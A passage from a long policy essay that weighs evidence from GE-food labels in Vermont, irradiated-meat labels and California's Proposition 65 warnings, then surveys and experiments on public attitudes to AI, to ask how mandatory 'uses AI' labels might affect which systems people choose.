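| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017, the gap in opposition between Vermont and the rest of the country was almost the same as in March 2014 and wider than in March 2015. The labels had no meaningful lasting effect by either comparison. The estimated fall in opposition depends heavily on two unusual surveys, one in March 2016, when opposition in Vermont was at its highest, and one in November 2016, when it was at its lowest. The trend model enlarges the estimate further because opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels. The model projects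 that rise forward and counts the increase that did not happen as part of the labels' effect.

March 2016 may have been a poor baseline. That month a bill to override Vermont's law failed in the US Senate, and food companies announced their national labels. The dispute could have temporarily inflamed opinion, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Five surveys are too few to confirm this, but opposition in Vermont rose by 0.24 points between November 2016 and March 2017 without any new labelling law, so swings nearly as large as the estimated effect can happen for other reasons. The standard error of 0.06 that Kolodinsky and Lusk report for the simple estimate reflects the number of people they interviewed and doesn't measure how often opinion in a single state moves this much by itself.

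Some objections matter less. The share of the Vermont sample aged 65 and over fell from 37 per cent before the labels to 28 per cent afterwards, but adjusting for age and other characteristics only lowers the simple estimate from 0.28 to 0.26. Leaving out the states around Vermont, where shoppers might have heard about the law, hardly changes the trend-adjusted estimate.

The surveys are therefore weak evidence that labels calm people, but better evidence that this label did not frighten them. If the words "produced using genetic engineering" had worked as a warning, opposition in Vermont should have ended up higher than before relative to the rest of the country, and it did not. Kolodinsky told Purdue University that the result was striking in a traditional "hot bed of GMO opposition". Vermont's history of opposition makes it a hard test in one way, but it also means many residents had settled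 views before they saw a label.

### What shoppers bought

Opinions only roughly predict purchases, and two teams looked at sales. *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the 2021 draft, found that Vermont's mandatory label had no effect on demand. Liaukonyte had also led the earlier laboratory study in which "contains" labels cut willingness to pay by 67 per cent.

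According to the draft, the team studied breakfast cereal purchases using checkout records from more than 10,000 grocery stores between 2012 and 2017. To estimate what would have happened in Vermont without the law, they built a "synthetic Vermont", a weighted mixture of Maine counties where cereal purchases had followed a pattern similar to Vermont's. Maine had passed its own labelling law, but the law depended on other states passing similar ones and never took effect.

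In the six months after July 2016, the market share of GE cereals in Vermont rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to synthetic Vermont, with a standard error of 1.9, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of more than 5. GE cereals had about 75 per cent of the Vermont market, according to Food Dive. If shoppers had valued them a quarter less once the law was in force, as the surveys and laboratory studies imply, their share should have fallen by much more than 2 points, though a small drop in value could have gone undetected.

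Shops in the Maine counties also sold the labelled boxes, so this comparison can't isolate the label's effect. The team therefore also compared sales within Vermont for the three months before and after April 2016, when the labels could first have reached the shops, and again found no significant change. This is more direct evidence about the label, but we can learn little from it about how people would respond to a label they were sure to notice.

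Buying habits had already changed while politicians were still debating the law. The published version attributes 36 per cent of the adoption of new non-GMO products to differences in consumer awareness tied to legislative activity. The draft put the figure at about a third. It followed 55 new non-GMO cereals and used Google searches for "GMO" to measure attention in each state. The cereals had a larger share of sales in states and months with more searches. Searches peaked around votes on labelling laws, even in states where the proposal lost. For 17 cereals that arrived during those peaks, the team estimated that the extra attention raised the average market share from 0.46 to 0.65 per cent.

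The same pattern appeared in Vermont over a longer period. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2013, about three years before the first compulsory label. Between that vote and March 2016, the share of non-GMO cereals rose by about 1.5 percentage points more in Vermont than in synthetic Vermont, with no significant difference in prices or in the number of products on sale. Campaigners told the researchers that they had spent those years holding local events, while the state ran information campaigns and asked residents to comment on the details of the rule. According to the draft, search data is an imperfect measure of all this because people who already dislike GMOs may also search for them more.

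On this account, the label itself gave committed avoiders no useful information because they could already look for the Non-GMO Project's label. Products with a verified non-GMO label had sales of more than $26 billion in 2019. In Chicago Booth's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales*, Liaukonyte says of such shoppers that "they've already made their choices".

The other team, Fan, Stevens and Thomas, did find an effect. In *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022), they report that sales of GE-labelled soup in Vermont fell by 5.9 per cent in July, the month the law was in force. Sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5 per cent and organic products by 1.7 per cent. All three changes reversed after the federal override, and sales of the labelled soup then rose by 6 per cent in the medium term. This later increase is less certain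 than the July fall, because in the team's 2020 draft soup sales recovered but stayed below their original level.

Grow's *The Food Label Effect*, an account of the study in a University of Wisconsin magazine, explains why the team chose soup. One manufacturer had put GE labels on its soups nationwide months before the law took effect, so shoppers in Vermont saw the same packaging as shoppers in the comparison states, Oregon and Washington. The label alone therefore can't explain why sales fell only in Vermont. The researchers attribute the drop to salience, meaning that publicity about the law made people notice words already on the can. Product shortages may also have contributed, because some buyers of non-GMO and organic products could have been replacing foods that manufacturers had stopped sending to Vermont.

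The soup and cereal results appear to conflict, but both are compatible with a brief, modest reaction to the publicity. A fall of 5.9 per cent in one month out of six averages about 1 per cent over the whole period, which is too small a change to detect in the cereal data.

Other researchers expect more lasting damage. The American Marketing Association's *How GMO Labels Affect Customer Decision Making with Food Purchases* (2022) summarises work by Kim, Kim and Arora, who conclude that compulsory "contains" labels reduce both the market share of GM brands and demand for the whole product category. They argue that the label gives shoppers another feature to evaluate and makes them pay less attention to price. That could well happen with a label that people notice, but any such effect on cereal in Vermont was too small to find.

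### Stigma or control

The CAST paper argues that process labels often stigmatise safe products. Shoppers take the label as a warning, shops stop selling the product to avoid trouble, and companies lose interest in developing the technology. The paper recommends compulsory labels only where scientists have shown that a product harms human health. It accepts voluntary labels if their claims are true and verifiable and the package also states the scientific consensus on whether the process matters.

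CAST cites trans fat labeling as an example of a compulsory label that worked. After scientists showed that trans fats damage health, the government required manufacturers to list them, and manufacturers changed their recipes until the fats had almost vanished from American food. Companies also dropped rbST milk because their customers disliked it, but without the same evidence of harm. Because a label can drive out harmless products as well as harmful ones, CAST wants evidence of harm before the government requires a label.

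The opposing view is that labels reassure people by giving them control. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that a simple disclosure may lower perceived risk because people feel able to choose, or because they trust a company that tells them what it does. Their data can't show whether either explanation is right. CAST accepts part of this argument and advises governments not to ban process labels, because people want control over what they eat and a ban could undermine trust in farming.

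Omitting a label can also cost a company money. In 2012 ABC News reported that many American meat products contained lean finely textured beef, a processed filler that became known as "pink slime". Regulators had approved it, and it wasn't on the label. Consumers felt deceived. McDonald's, Taco Bell and Burger King stopped using it, and the weekly profit of its producer, Beef Products Inc., fell from $2.3 million to $583,000. A label might have hurt sales from the beginning, but the company would not have been accused of hiding the ingredient.

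The two views differ most clearly on what happens over time. If labels stigmatise a product, the fall in demand should last or grow as shops respond, whereas if labels give people control, any early fall should fade as people get used to them. Milk fits the first prediction, and soup in Vermont fits the second. One possible reason is that worried customers could ask for rbST-free milk and shops could easily switch to it. GE labels, by contrast, appeared on much of the cereal aisle at about the same time, so no single brand stood out, and a shop that dropped every labelled cereal would have had few left to sell. If that is right, a label that appears on nearly every product creates less stigma, but it also gives customers less information.

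### What carries over to AI

The greatest difference between GE food and AI is how much the labelled products vary in risk. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which reviewed more than 900 studies spanning 20 years and found no substantiated evidence that eating GE crops endangers health. A shopper who switched to non-GMO cereal may have paid more, but as far as anyone knows, the switch did not affect her safety. Some people had other reasons to switch. The preamble to Vermont's law mentions biodiversity and religious objections, and a label can help people act on those.

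A label penalty could do much more harm or good with AI than it did with food. The food studies don't show which is more likely, because the approved products they covered had no proven differences in safety. They therefore provide no evidence on whether buyers avoid riskier products more than safer ones.

CAST's recommendation is also harder to apply to AI. A label required only where researchers have demonstrated harm would be informative if they had studied most systems. But GE crops had two decades of safety research behind them, and a new AI product may have almost none. Often, no harm would have been proven because nobody had looked for it, and a careless developer could avoid the label by not testing.

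The finding that Vermont's label had no effect on cereal sales may not transfer to AI either. It depended on a well-known free-from label that committed avoiders already used, and "human-made" marks are much newer. A compulsory AI label might therefore give people information they could not easily find before, and cause a larger drop in use. Cereal buyers could also switch to a near-identical product, while someone who turns down an AI symptom checker at midnight may have nothing else to consult.

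The effect of publicity seems more likely to carry over to AI, since it depends on public attention, not on anything specific to food. Vermonters changed what they bought while the law was still being debated, and so did shoppers in states where labelling proposals failed. If a debate about AI labels has the same effect, people may begin to avoid AI well before the first mandatory label appears. Researchers who compared use just before and just after an AI labelling law took effect would miss most of that change, and could wrongly conclude that the law had made no difference.

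## What do labels on irradiated food and California's chemical warnings show?

Shoppers who avoided GE food took no extra risk, as far as anyone knows. Avoiding irradiated meat can add risk, because the process named on the label makes the meat safer. A processor exposes the meat to gamma rays, X-rays or a beam of electrons, which damage the DNA of bacteria and parasites so that they die or stop multiplying. The meat does not become radioactive. *Meat Irradiation Technology Usage* (Feng, Ramos and colleagues, 2019) reports that the treatment removes 99 to 99.999 per cent of pathogens, depending on the food and the dose.

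The FDA, the US Department of Agriculture, the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization studied irradiated food in depth and concluded that it is safe. The FDA approved irradiation for poultry in 1990 and for red meat in 1997. In the United States, irradiated meat must carry the Radura symbol and the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation".

This label is informative in the sense used earlier, since it appears only on meat that has had most of its pathogens removed. A shopper who sees it should lower her estimate of the risk of food poisoning. *The Effect of Labeling on Mitigating Cognitive Biases about Food Irradiation* (Tatum, 2019) cites an official estimate that irradiating half of American meat and poultry would prevent 900,000 illnesses and 352 deaths. But the label mentions radiation and not pathogens, so a shopper who doesn't know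 what irradiation is for may well conclude that the meat is more likely to make her ill.

### Bids for a pork sandwich

In *Consumer Preferences for Food Irradiation*, Fox, Hayes and Shogren (2002) studied what people would pay for irradiated pork after hearing the arguments for and against it. Their 87 participants were food shoppers from Ames, Iowa. Each received an ordinary pork sandwich, which had the usual small chance of containing the parasitic worm *Trichinella*, and could bid to exchange it for one irradiated to kill the worm. They had to eat one of the two sandwiches before leaving.

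The auction had ten rounds and began with a neutral description of irradiation, the parasite and the odds of infection. Halfway through, some participants read a favourable description based on material from the American Council on Science and Health, including the fact that the FDA and the World Health Organization had approved irradiation. Others read an unfavourable description from the advocacy group Food and Water, Inc., which suggested that irradiation might cause cancer or destroy nutrients and pointed out that proper cooking also removes the danger of infection. A third group read both.

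Bids rose after the favourable description and fell after the unfavourable one. Among people who read both, bids fell and kept falling, and by the end 63 per cent of these people offered nothing, according to Iowa State University's *Negative Information Outweighs Positive in Food Safety Controversies* (2001). Reading both descriptions did not have a significantly different effect from reading only the unfavourable one, even though participants knew that an advocacy group had supplied it and that a range of scientific bodies disagreed.

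*Valuing Conflicting Public Information About a New Technology* (Rousu and Shogren, 2006) later used the same bids to work out who would buy the irradiated sandwich if it cost 30 cents more than the ordinary one.

| Description | People | Would buy before reading it | Would buy after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 18 | 7 (39%) | 10 (56%) |
| Unfavourable | 19 | 5 (26%) | 1 (5%) |
| Both | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

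Only three people changed their choice after the favourable description and four after the unfavourable one, so the first two rows are weak evidence by themselves. The third row is stronger evidence because ten of the 19 people who would have bought the irradiated sandwich decided against it after reading both sides, and nobody switched to it.

However, the favourable description was not useless. Rousu and Shogren valued each description by estimating how much better off it made the people who changed their choice. Averaged over everyone in the group, the unfavourable description was worth 38 cents a person when read alone and 12 cents when people also read the favourable one. This calculation assumes that people's later choice is the correct one. If the unfavourable description misled them, switching made them worse off, and the 38 cents measures its persuasiveness rather than its benefit.

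Participants who refused the irradiated sandwich also gave up very little safety. In *Experimental Methods in Consumer Preference Studies*, Fox, Hayes and colleagues describe earlier auctions in which the researchers put the chance of catching trichinosis from an ordinary pork sandwich at about 1 in 2.6 million. Giving up so little protection over a vague worry about cancer isn't very reckless. People might have chosen differently if the alternative had been an undercooked hamburger during an *E. coli* outbreak.

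Those earlier auctions used no campaign material, and people were much keener on irradiation. Of 44 participants, 38 bid something for the irradiated sandwich, and the average bid rose from 44 to 73 cents over the first ten rounds. Other participants began with the irradiated sandwich and could bid for an ordinary one. Of the 15 adults in this group, 11 did so, some offering more than $2, while only 5 of the 29 students bid, all offering less than 15 cents. Many of the students were studying science or engineering. As with rbST milk, some people had a strong aversion that the average doesn't show.

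Better information can persuade some people to accept irradiated food. Tatum describes a study in which Fox showed people a television report on the dispute and a point-by-point reply to the claims against irradiation. Afterwards, 82 per cent said they would buy irradiated food. Agri Marketing reports another comparison by Fox, in which 32 per cent of people favoured irradiation without a brochure and about two-thirds did with one, whether they thought it came from industry or from the government. These figures reflect stated intentions, not purchases, and a brochure can hold far more information than a label.

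### What the required words do

Everyone in the auctions knew which sandwich was irradiated, so the bids don't measure the effect of a label compared with no label. Tatum's experiment at Georgia State University made that comparison. He recruited people online and showed each of them one of eleven versions of a picture of bananas, chosen at random. One version had no irradiation label, one had only the Radura symbol, and one had the symbol with the words "treated with irradiation". The other eight added a sentence in favour of irradiation.

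| Label on the bananas | Attitude to eating them (out of 9) | Perceived safety (out of 9) | Intention to buy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.48 | 5.84 | 3.84 |
| Radura only | 5.03 | 5.10 | 3.42 |
| Radura and "treated with irradiation" | 4.11 | 4.49 | 3.03 |
| The same, with advice to look for the label "to stay healthy" | 5.08 | 5.07 | 3.44 |
| The same, with a statement that irradiation kills parasites and insects | 4.08 | 4.51 | 2.90 |

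The words accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in attitude and the symbol, called the Radura, for the rest. That fits a survey cited by Feng and colleagues, in which 67 per cent of consumers took the Radura for a mark of quality and only 6 per cent for a warning. People who don't know the symbol see a green plant in a circle, while the word "irradiation" sounds like something to avoid.

According to the dissertation's abstract, the added explanations had a moderate effect, but none of the eight labels with explanations did significantly better than the required label alone. The "stay healthy" label recovered about 70 per cent of the lost attitude score, but this may be luck, since it was the best of eight labels, each tested on roughly fifty people. Tatum expected the vivid sentence about parasites to work best, but it did no better than the required label, perhaps because telling people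 that a treatment kills insects mostly makes them think about insects in their fruit.

Bananas are also a poor product for showing the benefits of irradiation, because people peel them and seldom worry about getting sick from them. The experiment is good evidence that the required words lower people's opinion of a food, but it can't show how people would weigh those words against a danger they took seriously.

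### Why irradiated meat stayed rare

Shops sell very little irradiated meat. An aversion to the label would explain this, but so would the meat's price, a shortage of irradiation plants, or shops choosing not to stock it. Feng and colleagues interviewed 13 people who made decisions for meat processors, restaurants and large retailers. The barrier they cited most often was the belief that customers would refuse the product. Three of the five processors had made irradiated meat and stopped because it sold badly. Others mentioned the cost of trucking meat to a distant irradiation plant, and one restaurant company had found an odd taste in its tests. None of the companies had compared the cost of irradiation with the cost of a recall.

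Some of the evidence behind the companies' belief was one-sided. One processor found that customers were worried about irradiation, but had never asked them about the other treatments it used to kill microbes, which the law didn't require it to list on the package. If customers had read "washed in lactic acid" on the rival product, irradiation might have seemed less strange. Spices are a rough comparison. Feng and colleagues describe them as exempt from the labelling rule, and an advocate quoted in Meat+Poultry's *Gaining Favor Slowly* estimated that about a third of the spices Americans use are irradiated. One interviewee said shoppers don't object to irradiated spices, but wasn't sure whether this was because the spices carry no label or because few people know about the treatment.

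Sales of irradiated ground beef at the supermarket chain Wegmans varied widely under the same label. In *Testimony of Daniel R. Wegman* (2008), its chief executive told Congress that Wegmans began selling the beef in May 2002, with the word "irradiated" in the product's name. It trained staff, held press conferences and gave out samples. The beef reached about 5 per cent of the chain's ground beef sales, and as much as 10 per cent during heavy promotion. Sales stopped in January 2004 because SureBeam, the company that irradiated the meat, had closed. Wegmans brought the beef back in August 2006 with less promotion. In March 2008 it made up about 1 per cent of ground beef sales, though its share was rising. Customers paid 30 to 40 cents more per pound for it than for ordinary beef, even though Wegmans absorbed part of the extra cost.

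The label can't explain the drop from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, since it was on the package both times. Promotion and the two-year gap in supply are more likely causes. But the label may be one reason that, even when irradiated beef sold best, at least nine-tenths of the chain's ground beef sales were of ordinary beef. Comparing the two periods shows that much besides the label affects sales, but not how well irradiated beef would have sold without it.

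The supply problem was partly caused by low demand. In IFT's *Food Irradiation Future Still Bright*, Olson blamed SureBeam's bankruptcy mainly on overheads, because its customers used less than 5 per cent of its irradiation capacity. If processors ordered little because they expected shoppers to dislike the label, then the label helped to close the plants, and the lack of plants gave processors another reason not to irradiate. Retailers' caution would magnify a moderate aversion among shoppers, as it did with rbST milk.

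Irradiated fruit has sold better than irradiated meat. The University of California's agricultural extension service (UC ANR) reports that American retailers sold an estimated 30 to 35 million pounds of irradiated produce a year around 2011, mainly tropical fruit, compared with 15 to 18 million pounds of irradiated ground beef and poultry. Exporters irradiate mangoes and guavas to kill pests, because quarantine rules would otherwise keep the fruit out. A shop that refuses irradiated guavas may therefore have none to sell, whereas it can replace irradiated beef with ordinary beef.

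Several people in the industry want a different name for irradiation. Wegman asked Congress to allow the word "pasteurized" on beef that had received a minimum dose, and Tatum suggests "cold pasteurization". Either name would tell shoppers what the treatment achieves, which is closer to what they need to know about risk. But people who object to irradiation for other reasons would find it harder to avoid, and they might feel tricked if they found out later. Australia and New Zealand kept their compulsory irradiation label after a review. According to Food Irradiation Watch's *Labelling Review*, most submissions opposed removing it. Food Irradiation Watch campaigns against irradiation, and people who write to a government review are seldom typical shoppers, but the outcome shows that some of the public value the label for its own sake.

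### A warning on everything

California's Proposition 65 has the reverse problem. Its warnings name a danger, but they appear on so many harmless products that they do little to help people identify the dangerous ones. The law, which voters approved in 1986, requires a business with ten or more employees to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone to a chemical the state lists as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm.

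California's law makes it riskier for a business to leave out a warning than to print one. Private citizens and groups can sue a business that fails to warn and keep a quarter of any civil penalty. Once they show an exposure, the business must prove that the exposure is low enough to be exempt. For a carcinogen, this means no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people exposed at that level for a lifetime. Proving it can require laboratory tests and a toxicologist, while printing a warning costs almost nothing.

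Suppose, using invented figures, that a company that makes desk lamps thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $60,000. The expected cost is $6,000, so the company should print the warning unless worried customers would cost it more than that in profit. If most other lamps already carry a warning, customers ignore it and the lost profit is close to zero. Each needless warning therefore reduces the profit the next company loses by adding one, and honest companies with safe products have no reason to leave it off.

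A 2016 rule change made this even easier. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which administers the law, introduced a short warning for packages with little space. It could be as brief as "WARNING: Cancer", followed by a web address, and it didn't have to name a chemical. According to OEHHA's *Proposition 65 Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023), companies put the short warning on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves, which have plenty of room for a longer one. Some used it for chemicals sealed inside a motor, where no customer would touch them, and some used it only to protect themselves from lawsuits. An office manager at a company that made pet beds told a customer that nothing in the bed could cause cancer but that the company had to put the warning on everything, which the law does not require.

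Between January 2019 and March 2023, OEHHA wrote to 40 businesses, 33 of which used the short warning, and asked what exposures their warnings were for. Most did not identify an exposure likely to need a warning. The agency presumably wrote to businesses it had doubts about, so we can't infer from their answers what share of all California's warnings are needless.

A product that barely exceeds the legal threshold can also carry the same two or three words of warning as one that exceeds it a hundredfold. A shop worker wrote to OEHHA that some customers are numb to the warnings, while others want to know more and are frustrated that nobody can tell them. Both reactions are understandable when the warning doesn't specify the chemical or the amount.

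### Naming the chemical

OEHHA addressed the problem by making the short warning more specific. Since January 2025, a company that adopts the new wording must name at least one chemical for each type of harm it warns about. A lamp might now carry a warning of "cancer risk from exposure to formaldehyde". The new wording takes 8 to 14 words, compared with 2 to 5 in the old short warning and 26 to 44 in the full one, according to OEHHA's *Proposition 65 Final Statement of Reasons* (2024).

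The agency expects the rule to reduce over-warning because a company that has to name a chemical must first find out whether there is one, and some companies will discover that they don't need a warning. Customers can also look up a named chemical. In a survey that OEHHA commissioned, 66 per cent of respondents found a warning with chemical names more helpful than one without.

Manufacturers objected that the longer text would not fit on small products and might distract from other safety information. OEHHA kept the requirement but extended the transition from two years to three. The law firm Seyfarth explains that companies may keep printing the old warning until 1 January 2028, and that stock labelled before then can stay on sale indefinitely. Both versions are therefore on the shelves in late 2026.

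It is uncertain whether the reform will work. A cautious company could name a common contaminant such as lead without testing for it, and be as safe from lawsuits as before. The new warning also leaves out the amount of the chemical, so people can tell a product containing formaldehyde from one containing lead, but they still can't tell a trivial exposure from a serious one, which is what Robinson and colleagues wanted warnings to help them do.

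### What producers do about a label

A warning that customers ignore can still change what companies make, because removing the chemical lets a company avoid both the warning and the risk of a lawsuit over it. In 2011 California listed 4-methylimidazole, a by-product of making some kinds of caramel colouring. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their suppliers change the process so that colas sold in California would not need a cancer warning, and in 2012 they said they would extend the change to the rest of the United States. People in other states got the new recipe without seeing a warning. The health benefit was probably small, since the FDA said a person would have to drink more than a thousand cans a day to match the doses that caused cancer in rodents. The same pressure could do a lot of good with a more dangerous chemical.

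Over-warning weakens that pressure, because a company can print a vague warning and leave its product unchanged as long as the warning doesn't reduce sales. Having to print "formaldehyde" on the box gives the company more reason to use a different glue, so the reform may affect what manufacturers make more than what shoppers buy.

The irradiation label also changed what companies made, but it pushed them away from a process that makes food safer. Processors who gave up irradiation could use steam or acid washes instead, which they didn't have to mention on the package. One expert interviewed by Feng and colleagues thought a combination of other methods could remove about as many microbes. If so, the switch did little harm. But the label gave companies the same reason to switch whether or not the alternatives worked as well.

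How a company can avoid a label therefore matters as much as how customers react to it. Under Proposition 65, a company can remove a listed chemical or reduce exposure below a threshold, and either change lowers the risk the law addresses. But it can avoid an irradiation label only by not irradiating its food, and a bare "uses AI" label only by not using AI. A developer that halves the error rate of its triage software must still print the label, while a hospital that goes back to a paper checklist needs no label, even if the checklist misses more emergencies.

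## Do people judge AI as one thing or by the risk of each use?

People's existing views of AI partly determine whether a "uses AI" label puts them off triage software and camera software equally. If they dislike anything called AI, the label should make both less appealing. People who dislike some uses and welcome others can combine the label with what they know about the product, so it may not put them off some systems at all.

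### Opinion of AI in general

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI from that year, all of which recruited people at random. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the size of the positive minority depended a good deal on the question. In Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent of US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9 per cent said the reverse, and 37 per cent felt both equally. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34 per cent expected it to do more good than harm.

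Most Americans would also like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly.

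It is less clear that opinion is still getting worse. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of people who were mainly concerned rose from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. AI systems changed greatly over those three years, so the question is probably too general to reflect changes in what they can do or how dangerous they are. But Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier.

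Public dislike of AI is widespread mostly in richer countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Brazil was an exception in an international Pew Research Center survey, where about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, much like Americans and Italians, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. An AI label could therefore have quite different effects in Seoul and Chicago, and most of the evidence in this section comes from the United States and Britain.

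All these questions ask for one answer about everything called AI, so they can't distinguish people who dislike some uses from people who are hostile to AI as such. Pollsters have to ask about each use separately.

### Opinion of separate uses

Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). The table below shows six of those areas. In each row, the remaining respondents weren't sure.

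| Use | At least a small role for AI | No role at all |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% |
| Giving people mental health support | 46% | 36% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 33% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% | 60% |

Someone who rejected every use of AI would answer "no role at all" every time. Only 12 per cent gave that answer about the weather, so at most about one American adult in eight rejects AI entirely. Half of the same sample were more concerned than excited about AI in general, so most of the concerned group must make exceptions for some uses.

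The exceptions don't follow risk very closely, though. Most people accepted AI in criminal investigations, where a false match can put an innocent person in prison. Two-thirds wanted no AI in judging whether two people could fall in love, where a mistake often does little harm, and 73 per cent wanted none in advising people about faith in God.

People seem to judge AI by whether a task means working through a lot of data or understanding a particular person. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies comparing reactions to AI and to humans. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a human and didn't think the task called for personal treatment. These conditions sometimes overlap with risk, since psychotherapy is both personal and dangerous to get wrong. But someone applying them would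 also refuse a harmless AI matchmaker and accept a fraud detector that wrongly stops people's benefits.

British respondents distinguish between uses too. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 people how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. The table shows six of them, from their report *How do people feel about AI?* (2025).

| Use | See it as beneficial | Are concerned about it |
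|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents saw a benefit in general-purpose chatbots and 36 per cent saw one in mental health chatbots, although both can run on the same underlying model. The institute points out that some respondents may not have known how similar the two can be. Either way, they were judging each chatbot by its use rather than its technology, as a sensible buyer would if a label named only the technology.

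Again, the order does not follow risk as the law defines it. Police facial recognition and welfare assessment both appear in the AI Act's Annex III, but they are 44 points apart in perceived benefit. Nine in ten people had heard of police facial recognition, while only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims. Most people who rated the welfare software were therefore reacting to a description they had just read, and most who saw a label on a real benefits letter would be learning about this use of AI for the first time.

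Averages conceal some people whose concern does follow risk. In the same survey, 57 per cent of Black respondents were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The institute cites earlier research in which facial recognition systems classified the faces of white men more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. A group that faces more errors has more reason to worry, so the gap looks like a fairly accurate response to unequal risk. (The sample had only 198 Black respondents, but a gap of 18 points is too large to blame on that.)

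The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* tested more directly whether people take risks into account, by asking respondents to choose between pairs of AI applications with stated risks and benefits. The application generally influenced their choices more than its stated risks or benefits did. They liked AI that detects cancer or finds people in need of financial support, and disliked AI that marks homework or predicts who will fail to repay a loan. So people who know what a system is for may largely have made up their minds before they read how risky it is. The stated risks did have some effect, because clear measures to reduce them made people more willing to accept the AI.

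Judging AI by its use helps people choose between a camera and a triage system, but not between two triage systems, or between a mental health chatbot that psychiatrists tested for a year and one built over a weekend. Both chatbots would fall in the bottom row of the British table and carry the same label. Yet this choice is often the most important for safety, because a person who needs help at night is more likely to be choosing between two chatbots than between AI systems with different uses.

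### Adding the words "artificial intelligence"

Surveys about separate uses of AI can't measure how much the "AI" label itself lowers acceptance, because they don't compare each use with a version without AI. Someone who wants no AI in mental health support might object to any software there, in which case the "AI" label wouldn't make them less accepting of the product.

In six experiments, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed participants descriptions of goods or services that were identical except that some included the term "artificial intelligence". Participants who saw the term rated themselves less likely to buy. This supports the second premise of the concern, that labels trigger the dislike.

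The researchers propose that the term makes people less willing to buy a product by lowering emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and secure they feel about relying on it, as distinct from whether they think it works. In a mediation analysis, they estimated how much the term lowered emotional trust and how strongly that trust predicted the intention to buy. Together, the two effects accounted for a fall in intention. The evidence for the first effect is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the term. They did not randomly assign levels of trust, so the link between trust and intention could partly run the other way. Someone who had already decided against a product might report less trust in it for that reason.

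The fall was larger for products that people saw as high-risk. In the study's statistical model, the term "artificial intelligence" damaged emotional trust more when the product seemed risky. If that holds generally, the label penalty differs between systems, and the third premise looks weaker.

But perceived product risk differs from the actual risk of the AI. In consumer research, a product is risky if the buyer could lose a lot, including money, from a bad purchase. An expensive television can count as risky even though its AI only sharpens the picture. People may see little risk in a companion chatbot that is free and looks like a toy, although it might give terrible advice to a lonely teenager.

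In the earlier logit example, people chose between a safe AI system, a risky AI system and a pharmacist, and average harm without a label was 5.1 per 1,000 people. Suppose a label carries a penalty of 1.2 for whichever AI system looks riskier and 0.4 for the other. Harm falls to 3.6 if the risky system looks riskier, but rises to 6.1 if the safe one does, perhaps because it resembles a medical device while the risky one resembles a game. Cicek and colleagues varied how risky the product seemed, not how often its AI went wrong, so their result is compatible with both cases.

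Purchase intentions are also a poor guide to purchases, as the cereal sales in Vermont showed. The experiments on AI are best treated as early results, because they date from 2024 or before and many more people have used a chatbot since then. Experience could reduce the penalty if the products prove useful, or increase it if they disappoint.

The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues found whole classes of task in which people preferred AI, which limits what we can conclude about general hostility to AI. It doesn't overturn the finding by Cicek and colleagues about the label, because the studies it covers compared AI with a human, while Cicek and colleagues compared a product described as using AI with one whose description didn't mention how it worked. A customer might trust AI more than a clerk to spot a fraudulent payment and still find "protects your account" more appealing than "protects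 your account with artificial intelligence".

### The same system under other names

Companies can describe much of what the law calls AI as an algorithm, a statistical model or software. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, to test whether the name matters. The term affected people's perceptions of the system, such as how complex it seemed, and their evaluations of it, such as how much they trusted it.

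The system stayed the same, so part of the reaction to an AI label is a reaction to the word itself. This is the clearest evidence for a milder kind of blanket hostility, in which people rank uses sensibly but rate each one a little lower for being AI. A bank that calls its credit model "artificial intelligence" may therefore lose customers to a bank that runs much the same model and calls it "automated scoring". A law that lets companies choose the term puts the more candid ones at a disadvantage. Requiring the word "AI" would remove that disadvantage, but customers still couldn't tell which model makes fewer mistakes.

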